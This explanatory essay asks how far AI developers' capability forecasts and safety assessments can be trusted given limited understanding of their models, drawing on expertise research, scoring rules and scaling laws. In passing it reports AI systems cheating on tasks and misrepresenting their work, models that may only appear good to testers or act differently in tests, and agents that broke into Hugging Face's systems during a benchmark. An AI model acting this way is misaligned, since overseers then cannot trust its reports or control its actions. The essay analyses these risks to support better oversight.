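# Uncertainty about AI progress and the limits of expert judgement when developers do not fully understand their systems

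## The claim and the ideas needed to follow it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them. Governments, investors and the public rely on those companies' staff to tell them what AI will be able to do in the coming years and whether a particular model is safe to use. Neither question can be answered with a formula, so the answers rest largely on expert judgement, an estimate or verdict based on a specialist's trained assessment rather than on a calculation or test alone.

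This reliance assumes that the developers (the companies and staff who build frontier models) are experts on what they build. Some researchers now argue that this may stop being true. Part of their argument is the old point that nobody writes a model's behaviour by hand, and developers concede that they do not fully understand their models, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain*. The newer part is that research staff at leading companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all of their coding, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). A person who neither designed a system's behaviour nor wrote the code behind it begins to resemble a customer with unusually good access more than an engineer. If so, developers' forecasts of the capability trajectory (how AI systems' abilities change over time) and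 their safety assessments (reasoned verdicts on how much risk a model poses) may deserve less trust than they get.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the danger lies more in the volume of AI output than in its difficulty, because it can swamp human reviewers long before it becomes too hard for an expert to follow. They also argue that approval without comprehension is worthless. If they are right, the loss of understanding is reversible in principle, since someone could stop and read the output.

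CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. According to its report, some observers expect people to become less able to understand and control AI, while others regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers an analogy that supports the second view. Most programmers no longer write assembly, the low-level instructions that a processor executes. They write in higher-level languages, which a program called a compiler translates, and the resulting software is more complex than before but still behaves roughly as they intended.

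The analogy is good but imperfect. Engineers specified the compiler's rules, and compiler bugs are rare. An AI agent, however, is itself a product of training, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. The analogy therefore holds only to the extent that people can catch such failures.

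The claim that poor understanding leads to poor judgement also needs an argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they could predict its effects fairly well because they had seen many patients take it. Whether AI developers are in a similar position depends on what they don't understand and how much relevant experience they have.

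### How developers train a model

Ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, whereas a frontier model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for multiplying and adding them. Text goes in as numbers and passes through many layers of this arithmetic. A language model then outputs a probability for each fragment of text that might come next.

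The weights start out more or less random, so the first predictions are useless. Training then repeats one step. The computer takes a passage from the training data, has the model predict the next fragment, and measures the error: large if the model gave the real continuation a low probability, small if it gave a high one. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

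new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Suppose a weight is 0.500, and the error would rise at a rate of 2 per unit increase in the weight. With a step size of 0.001, the new value is 0.500 − 0.001 × 2 = 0.498. The computer does this for all the weights at once, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a first stage of training that covers billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

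Later stages apply the same kind of adjustment to a different target. Developers may reward answers that human raters prefer, or answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. They decide many things, including the data, the network's layout and what counts as success, but they do not decide how the network meets the target. The optimisation finds features that reduce the error and keeps them. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a network trained on images may come to detect edges in its early layers and faces in its deeper ones, though nobody wrote a detector for either.

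This is why a developer can document training completely and still have no explanation of the result. A company could store every training document, every line of code and the value of every weight after every step, and another team with the same hardware could rerun the process and get essentially the same model. But if someone asked why the model refuses one request and grants another that looks almost identical, they could read directly from the records only that these weights, applied to these inputs, produce those outputs. That is correct, but it doesn't help anyone predict how the model will respond to the next request. A useful explanation would have to be much shorter than the computation and let people predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Interpretability research looks for such explanations of a model's behaviour in its internal computations.

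Bodkin and colleagues quote Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, who write that a system's behaviour is "neither expressed intentionally by designers in software program code nor legible (yet)" from the code and the weights. Bodkin and colleagues contrast this with nuclear power, where regulators certify that a reactor operator understands the plant. Regulators can do this because the plant runs on well-understood principles, but there is no comparable body of theory on which to examine anyone about a frontier model.

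### Three things a developer might understand

When people say that developers "do not understand" their systems, they may mean any of three things.

The phrase may refer to knowing which computations inside the network produce a given behaviour, and why. Developers have never had this knowledge of a large model, except in fragments, so they can't lose it by handing work to AI. Their knowledge could even grow if AI systems turn out to be good at interpretability research.

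Understanding a model may mean knowing about the code and experiments that produced it. Someone chose a dataset, changed a setting, ran a comparison and concluded that the change helped. People learn these details by doing the work themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the human role narrowing at each step of development, as staff move from writing code towards only reviewing it. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers with less hands-on involvement could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to spot errors. They also see reasons for hope. AI systems leave extensive logs, including chains of thought (the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers), which could make their work easier to audit than a human colleague's. Automation might also free up researchers' time for checking, though Chan and colleagues add that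 companies may use that time to make models more capable.

Or it may refer to whether the model's outputs are right: whether a proof holds, a program works as intended, or the conclusion of an experiment follows from the data. The difficulty of checking this varies enormously with the task. A proof-checking program can confirm a formal proof line by line, but no similar tool exists for a research plan or an argument that a model is safe.

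A developer can have any one of these without the others. A team that wrote all its training code by hand could know the code and experiments thoroughly but be unable to explain any of the model's answers. A mathematician with a proof checker can be sure that an output is correct while knowing nothing about the network or its training. An interpretability researcher might trace a behaviour inside a downloaded model without ever having seen its training code. An engineer who is not a chemist may know every detail of how a model learned chemistry but have no idea whether its proposed synthesis would work.

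Bodkin and colleagues make the same distinction in their proposal, in which independent auditors question staff, who must answer without AI help, about a piece of development work. Staff would need to understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process deeply, and to know the findings well. The auditors would not expect them to explain the root causes of the model's behaviour any further than the industry as a whole can. A company could therefore pass every such audit without knowing more than anyone else about how its model works internally.

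Chan and colleagues define oversight as a combination of understanding and control. An overseer understands the development process and uses that understanding to steer it, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. Someone who understands the process but has no time or authority to intervene fails at oversight, and so does someone who can stop the process but doesn't know when to.

Each kind of understanding needs its own evidence. Laboratory work on models provides evidence of how well people understand the internal workings, while observing staff and their review habits provides evidence of how well they understand the code and experiments. To learn whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones, researchers need tasks where the researchers know the answer and the person judging does not. A finding that engineers read less code than before is some evidence about their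 grasp of the code, but almost none about whether the code works. The two kinds of judgement at issue probably also draw on different kinds of understanding, with capability forecasts relying more on knowledge of what developers have tried and what worked, and safety assessments relying more on understanding the internal workings and checking outputs.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How much developers' judgement matters depends on what other evidence is available. The standard way of thinking about this comes from the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguished three situations in which people speak of probability. Examples of the three are a die, a new drug and a technology with no precedent.

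Anyone can work out the chance of rolling a six with a fair die from the symmetry of the cube. The chance that a new drug causes a side effect has to be measured, for example by giving the drug to thousands of patients in a trial and counting how many suffer the effect. The count gives the rate for the group, and a particular patient's risk may be higher or lower. Knight's example was fire insurance, where no two buildings are quite alike. A technology without precedent has no earlier cases to count. Knight called a judgement about such a technology an "estimate", which he described as a judgement made with no valid basis for grouping the case with others.

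Knight reserved "risk" for situations where the distribution of outcomes in a group of cases is known, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for situations where it isn't, usually because the situation is nearly unique. He treated the difference as a matter of degree, since no situation is completely unique and anyone can group cases together by defining similarity loosely enough. That looseness causes much of the trouble in forecasting AI. One forecaster compares AI to electricity and the steam engine, another compares it to earlier software, and a third thinks it has no parallel, so they reach different answers before looking at any data about AI.

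Deep uncertainty is a later and broader idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the research organisation RAND, define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right model of how the main driving forces relate to one another
- the probabilities to attach to the key quantities in that model
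- how to value the possible outcomes

Later work that builds on Lempert and on Walker, such as *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, adds disagreement over the boundaries of the system.

The phrase "cannot agree" matters because experts can each be confident and still give conflicting answers. As a group they may then face deep uncertainty, which no single expert's confidence removes.

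Lempert and colleagues had horizons of decades in mind, but forecasts of AI meet their definition over a few years. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that between now and 2030 progress slows or levels off, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically. Dramatic acceleration depends partly on whether AI systems speed up AI research. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Some analysts expect such gains to compound, while others expect a shortage of computing power to limit them. More careful measurement of today's systems may not settle this dispute, because it is about which model of AI progress is right. People also disagree about whether faster progress would be good on balance. The boundary question matters for AI too, because the result of a safety assessment may differ depending on whether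 it covers a model on its own or the same model with tools, internet access and a thousand copies of itself to work with.

Some questions about AI are much closer to the drug trial, such as how the next model in a series will do on a familiar type of test three months from now.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Knight also observed that when people make an estimate, as experts do, they separately judge how good that estimate is. He saw only one general way to find out how good someone's estimates are, which was to collect many of them and count how often they turned out to be right.

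Modern forecasting research systematically measures calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of them happen, and overconfident if only fifty do.

The most common scoring rule comes from Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau, who wanted a rule that gave weather forecasters no reason to report anything but their real beliefs. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, the score for one forecast is

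(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. The first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Had it not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those in the modern form.

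One score says little, because the 10% forecaster may have been right about the odds and unlucky. Over many forecasts the luck averages out. If an event really has probability *q* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

*q*(*f* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the squared term before it is smallest when *f* equals *q*. So forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe. When the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a forecast of 60%.

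Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In an example from Brier, it rained on three of ten occasions. Someone who forecast a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone tell which occasions would be wet. Those constant forecasts score 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which separated wet occasions from dry ones with some success, scored 0.19.

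This method has two limits that matter a great deal for AI. First, it handles rare events badly. If one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%, and nothing happens, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. The tenfold disagreement might decide whether a company releases a model, but the scores differ by only about 0.0001. Second, the method assumes that past questions resemble the next one. A good record on forecasts about the last three generations of models is evidence about the next generation only to the extent that the new models are similar and developed in a similar way.

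### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers both halves of the claim, the loss of understanding and the loss of reliable judgement.

- Theories of expertise, mostly from psychology, state the conditions under which trained judgement becomes reliable. They give a list of things to check in AI development. Whether the conditions hold there is a separate, factual question.
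- Laboratory studies of models test how far researchers can explain or predict behaviour. Their results may not carry over from one behaviour, or one model, to another.
- Observations inside AI companies show how the work has changed. Much of this material comes from the companies themselves, and records of who wrote or reviewed the code do not measure what anyone still understands.
- Controlled experiments that assign people at random to work with or without AI can pin a change in skill or self-knowledge on the AI. The price is usually a short task, with participants who do not build frontier models.
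- Experiments on judging AI work use problems with known answers to find out whether people, alone or with help, can recognise a correct output that they could not have produced.
- Surveys record what experts expect, and scored forecasts compare expectations with events. Scoring works only for questions that have already resolved, which favours short horizons.
- Trend models extend measured quantities into the future. Their main virtue is that the assumptions are on the page for others to attack; they cannot establish that a trend will last.
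- Case reports of safety assessments, and of outside reviews of them, come closest to the decisions that matter. They are few, and developers control much of what reviewers get to see.

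## Theory: when expert judgement deserves trust

For decades, psychologists came to opposite conclusions about expert judgement. Gary Klein and his colleagues watched fire commanders and intensive-care nurses at work and were impressed by their judgement. Daniel Kahneman and others looked for errors in professional judgement and found many, often in fields where simple statistical formulas did better than the professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out who was right and found that they agreed on most points.

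### Regularity, practice and feedback

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" starts from Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory, which supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill does much the same thing as a child who can tell a dog from a cat. Reliable intuition therefore needs an environment in which certain cues regularly go with certain outcomes, and a person who has learned those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

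An expert's judgement can deserve trust even if the expert can't name the cues behind it. Nurses in a neonatal unit could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues, some new to the medical literature. Judgement can also deserve trust when chance affects the outcomes. Good poker players lose many hands, but their bets make money over time.

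Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this kind of skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but he remained just as confident. People's confidence depends largely on how well their evidence fits together, and weak evidence can fit together well. A safety team whose ten tests share a flaw could easily feel more certain than a team with two sound tests.

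Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. He found that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Experts did better where outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the thing they were judging stayed the same. Assessing how a frontier model will behave is closer to the admissions officer's job than to the grain inspector's, even though the model is a manufactured object.

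Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts perform well and one of professions whose experts perform poorly. Auditors, for instance, can be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. It also leads to overconfidence, because neither the professionals nor their clients can easily tell where the skill ends.

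Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it provides accurate feedback and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased. The blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting. His wicked example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions appeared accurate.

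### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting. Between 1984 and 2003, he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 specialists, including government officials, professors and journalists. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that participants typically rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. For example, the outcomes might be that a country's growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

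*Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, Tetlock's summary of his research, reports that the experts he studied often did little better than chance, and that formulas simply extending past trends usually beat them. Experts who appeared most in the media tended to do worse than less famous colleagues. Those who explained everything with one big theory also tended to do worse, especially on long-term forecasts in their own field.

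Kahneman and Klein went too far in concluding from this that long-range political forecasting is impossible. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) re-examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 whose 25-year deadlines had passed. Participants estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast border changes and secessions.

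In forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057 (lower is better). On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. There were only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only three countries changed nuclear status. This is too little data for strong conclusions, but the result counts against the view that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. It also suggests that expertise helps with some long-range questions but not with others that seem about equally hard.

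### Four judgements about AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers compare models. Someone who forecasts next year's top score on a benchmark can use earlier scores, gets an exact answer within a year and can practise on dozens of other benchmarks. Of the four judgements considered here, this is the most like weather forecasting. Its main weakness is that the trend may not be stable, since a new training method can break it. A benchmark also stops being informative once models score near 100%. Even with the advantages of this task, experts may not improve much on a mechanical prediction, such as a line drawn through past scores. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical prediction beat professionals in 63 studies and lost in only 8.

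Forecasts of when a distant milestone will arrive, such as the year when AI can do every paid job as well as people can, are hard to trust mainly because forecasters get so little feedback. They get one answer, possibly decades late, and can't practise. The regularity of AI progress is also doubtful, because forecasters disagree about which past technologies to learn from. The nuclear result offers only limited reassurance, because those specialists had 21 candidates to compare and most of their advantage came from separating likely cases from unlikely ones. AI experts might similarly be better at predicting which milestones will come first than at dating any of them.

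Researchers who predict whether a training run will give a model a new ability get fairly good feedback, because they can test the model when the run ends. But they may lack valid cues. They have to judge from earlier and smaller models, none of which has the ability, and large runs cost so much that even a senior researcher has seen only a few. A researcher might predict a model's overall error very well and still have no skill at predicting a particular ability.

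Poor feedback does more damage to judgements about whether a model is safe. If a company releases a model that it considers safe and no disaster follows, its staff may have been right or lucky. If it withholds a model as too dangerous, they never find out whether it was. Developers who retrain a model until it passes their safety tests also risk repeating the typhoid doctor's mistake, because the retraining produced the result that seems to prove them right. They get plenty of feedback on common, visible failures and probably become good at judging those. Like the auditors, they may then carry that confidence over to rare or concealed failures, which they have had little chance to learn about.

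Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but their conditions also apply to safety assessments, even though these involve tests and explicit argument. The conditions would not apply to a calculation from a well-tested theory, but no such theory of frontier models exists. People therefore still need learned skill, as much as a nurse does, to judge which tests to run, how worrying a result is and when they have enough evidence.

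### Predicting a more capable system

Another argument implies that some predictions would stay out of reach however much experts practised. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict all its moves, but they could still predict that it would beat most opponents.

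An observer can be unsure of every move in a chess game and still be sure of the result. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and the observer gives each a 5% chance. A second program picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose because of what the observer knows about how each program chooses. That knowledge also affects how the observer should interpret a surprising move, which is probably a good move the observer missed if Deep Blue plays it and probably a blunder if the random program does.

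The most important difference between Deep Blue and a frontier model is that Deep Blue had a known goal, winning at chess. Its programmers wrote the criterion it used to rank positions, so they had good reason to think it would use its ability to pursue that goal. Nobody writes a trained model's goals in this way, and it may not have stable goals at all. An observer can try to infer them from the model's past behaviour, but more than one goal usually fits. A model that has always satisfied its testers may be disposed to do good work or to do whatever looks like good work to testers, and its record so far would be the same in either case.

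We can predict some things about a system without knowing its goal. Arbital's example is an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables, which people could recognise as well designed without knowing its purpose. Similarly, one might expect a very capable system to acquire resources that are useful for almost any goal. That prediction is much less informative than knowing who will win a chess game, because the outcome could still be good or bad for everyone else.

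Reviewers also find it harder to tell whether a surprising step in AI-written research is brilliant or a blunder. Deep Blue's record justified giving its surprising moves the benefit of the doubt. Current AI systems are strong at some tasks and unreliable at others, so a reviewer who can't follow a step doesn't know whether it deserves the same trust.

Greater ability does not guarantee success outside a closed game. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after twelve bounces, and no amount of intelligence would let anyone predict the path much further.

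The argument rules out predicting a stronger player's moves unaided, but developers can run a model and see what it does. They face the full difficulty only in situations they can't reproduce beforehand. Even so, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that whoever approves an AI system's successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will do, which matters when AI systems help to build their successors. Deep Blue's programmers could base that kind of approval on their knowledge of how its search worked, but developers of frontier models have to rely much more heavily on tests.

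### Relying on someone who knows more

Experts themselves depend on things they don't understand. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was reached. None of them could have done the experiment alone. Hardwig concludes that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has that evidence.

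This suggests that developers need not understand everything they sign off. An engineer who has never read a colleague's code may be no worse off than one of the 99 physicists. But Hardwig adds that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. He also thinks that bias and bad faith matter less among peers, because peers can detect them by testing one another's arguments. If an AI system did the work and no person can follow it, the system has no human peers who could test its arguments in this way.

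Hardwig thought that laypeople should usually defer to experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how they could choose between experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

These tests work reasonably well for choosing between, for example, a developer and an outside critic. An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Staff whose company sells a model have a similar interest in finding it safe. The tests work less well when the better-informed party is the AI.

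An expert's arguments help a layperson who can check the premises and the reasoning. For a layperson who cannot, Goldman allows giving some weight to which expert answers objections better, though he warns that a polished performance can mislead. This warning matters more when the arguments come from an AI model, because developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and that training may be what makes an answer persuasive.

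Agreement fails if it comes from copies of the same model. Suppose a model endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. For someone who started at 50%, its endorsement raises the probability of the claim to 80%. A second, independent system of the same quality would raise it to about 94%:

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

If the second system always repeats the first, its endorsement adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%, even with a thousand copies. Goldman makes the same point about a guru's followers. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument does not always hold. A follower may have chosen the guru for good reasons, which would make the choice some evidence, but a copy of a model has made no such choice. Agreement between different models from different companies is better evidence,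 though similar training data could give them similar errors.

Credentials are a weaker guide to expertise once a system knows more than its examiners, because examiners can certify only the answers they can check. Using another AI as the examiner brings back the question of whether the two systems' judgements are independent. Outsiders can identify the company's interests, but they have no comparable way to learn whether the model has a disposition that distorts its answers.

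Track records are the grounds for trust least weakened when developers do not fully understand their systems. Goldman points out that anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can assess today. For example, people who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens. Similarly, a person can see whether AI-written software runs or a proposed repair works without knowing how the system arrived at it. But a track record covers only claims that become checkable, and it is unclear how much of one model's record carries over to the next.

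### The sceptical argument and the reply from engineering

Put together, these points make a case against relying on developers' judgement:

1. Expert judgement deserves special trust only if the expert has learned from repeated, accurate feedback, or can derive the answer from a well-tested theory.
2. Developers have had no such feedback on distant milestones or on rare, severe failures of new models.
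3. They have no well-tested theory from which to derive the answers.
4. Handing more of the work to AI makes it harder for them to acquire either.
5. They can't fill the gap by asking the AI, because they can't check its reliability on these questions.
6. Therefore their judgement on these questions deserves little more trust than that of a well-informed outsider.

This conclusion does not cast doubt on developers' short-range forecasts, and it gives no reason to think that outsiders do better. It also doesn't support optimism, since people who can't tell that a model is safe may be equally unable to tell that it is dangerous. Premise 4 is the least secure, because AI might also speed up the search for a theory.

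The best reply is to dispute premise 1. Engineers and doctors have often relied on things they couldn't explain. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, and doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. In both cases, people started without a theory or any special intuition and learned by testing what they had and watching what happened. If developers can do the same with AI, their lack of understanding matters much less.

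Experts can judge something reliably without understanding how it works when tests resemble actual use and failures show up quickly. Thalidomide shows what can happen otherwise. Doctors gave it to pregnant women in the late 1950s, before anyone had properly tested its effects on unborn children, and thousands of babies were born with severe malformations. Nobody understood how aspirin worked at the time either. The difference was that earlier experience with thalidomide did not cover its use in pregnancy.

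Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a model passes all of *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. This calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of later use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Unlike a pill, a model can respond to being in a trial, because its behaviour depends on its input, which may differ between a test and real work.

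Testing by experience also requires that people can recover from the failures. Steam boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century and killed thousands of people, but each explosion was local, and engineers could study the wreckage and build the next boiler differently. The reply from engineering therefore applies to a coding assistant whose mistakes a company can find and reverse, but not to a failure so large or so hard to undo that nobody could apply the lesson.

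## How far developers can explain and predict their models

Developers can predict a model's average error quite accurately before a large training run starts. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as the network, the training text or the computing power grows. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out that scaling laws describe error, not performance on particular tasks. In that paper's tests, models' factual knowledge did not improve with size in the way their procedural abilities did.

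### Scaling laws

The error on one fragment of text is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that really came next. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and 5% gives 3.0. Researchers average this over a large body of text that was not in the training data. A common way to write the law for computing power is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

- *L* is the average error.
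- *C* is the computing power spent on training, counted in arithmetic operations.
- *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next.
- *A* is a constant that sets the size of the remaining, reducible error.
- *b* sets how quickly that reducible error shrinks.

Developers train a series of small models, find the values of *E*, *A* and *b* that best fit the results, and use them to predict the error of a much larger run. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it falls by 11%. Halving the reducible error would take about a million times as much computing power.

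An average like this can conceal a large change in one ability. Suppose one fragment in 100,000 is the answer to a certain kind of chemistry problem, and a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 1% while a larger model gives it 90%. The error on those fragments falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over all the text falls by only 0.000045. A company could therefore forecast *L* almost perfectly without knowing that its next model could solve these problems.

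### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues documented abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, which they called emergent. On some tasks, smaller models did no better than random guessing, while models past a certain size scored well above chance. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding among the examples. If abilities do appear this way, developers can't predict them from experiments on small models, because the scores look the same whether or not a jump is coming.

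Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps might come from how the tests were scored. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. When researchers instead measured the probability that models gave to the right answer, they found smooth improvement.

Scoring can have this effect on a ten-step task, for example. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure makes the whole task fail, the task succeeds with probability *p*^10.

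| Success at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who recorded only completed tasks would see a model that could hardly do the task followed by one that usually could, and would miss the steady rise in success at each step from 70% to 95%. The same arithmetic affects a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Raising success at each step from 95% to 99% lets a model take about 69 steps, rather than about 14, before its chance of completing them all drops to half.

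Schaeffer's argument makes emergence less mysterious, but it gives forecasters limited help. They have to know what the steps are and measure each one separately, and small errors in *p* become large errors in the forecast for the whole task. Someone who forecasts 90% per step when the true rate is 95% will expect the model to succeed about a third of the time, but it will succeed more than half the time. The formula also fails if a model can detect and correct its own errors. People worried about a cyberattack, for example, care whether a model can carry out the whole attack, so for them the jump is real even if the steps improved smoothly.

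Better scoring doesn't remove every sudden jump in measured ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites other work from that year in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent".

### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Because average error is predictable, researchers have tried to use it to predict test scores. They plot small models' scores against their average error and extend the trend to larger models. In the best cases, a simple transformation of the error puts the points on a straight line. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that this worked for 18 of them, or 39%. On each of the other 28, scores either got worse as the error fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

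Seemingly harmless choices could also reverse a result. On a question-answering test called CoQA, one collection of training text seemed better than another when researchers measured average error on ordinary web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Two research teams used ten of the same tests and found different trends on three of them. Scores on a test of common sense rose steadily for one team but went up and down for the other, whose version offered fewer answer choices. On another test, one team saw no trend because its models' average errors were too similar to reveal one.

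This evidence comes from two projects, and the largest models in one of them had about a billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have. Lourie and colleagues also think that better techniques may solve the problem, as happened with training, which used to be unreliable and is now routine. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of fixed formulas to make the forecast. It says that reliable prediction of task performance "remains a challenge", but it cites Lourie and colleagues for this, so the statement isn't independent evidence.

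### Training runs as experiments

Frontier companies have data on large training runs that academics do not, so they may be better at prediction than the published work suggests. But in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the study of these systems as largely an experimental science. He writes that his colleagues try to design algorithms on sound principles and make testable predictions, but that the large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

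He adds that the results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. Current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, so a rising test score is a poor guide to abilities that are harder to measure. AI also has a different mix of strengths from people. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image. If a human colleague can answer such questions, we can safely assume they can also count the objects. Pachocki expects that it will become harder to tell exactly how capable AI is as it overtakes people in more respects.

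Pachocki is most worried about generalisation, meaning how a model applies what it learned in training to situations that training did not cover. In his example, from July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents kept to one limit by not trying to trick people into helping them, but they took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Alignment methods aim to get an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Without a theory to predict whether they will work, he thinks checking them by experiment is arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

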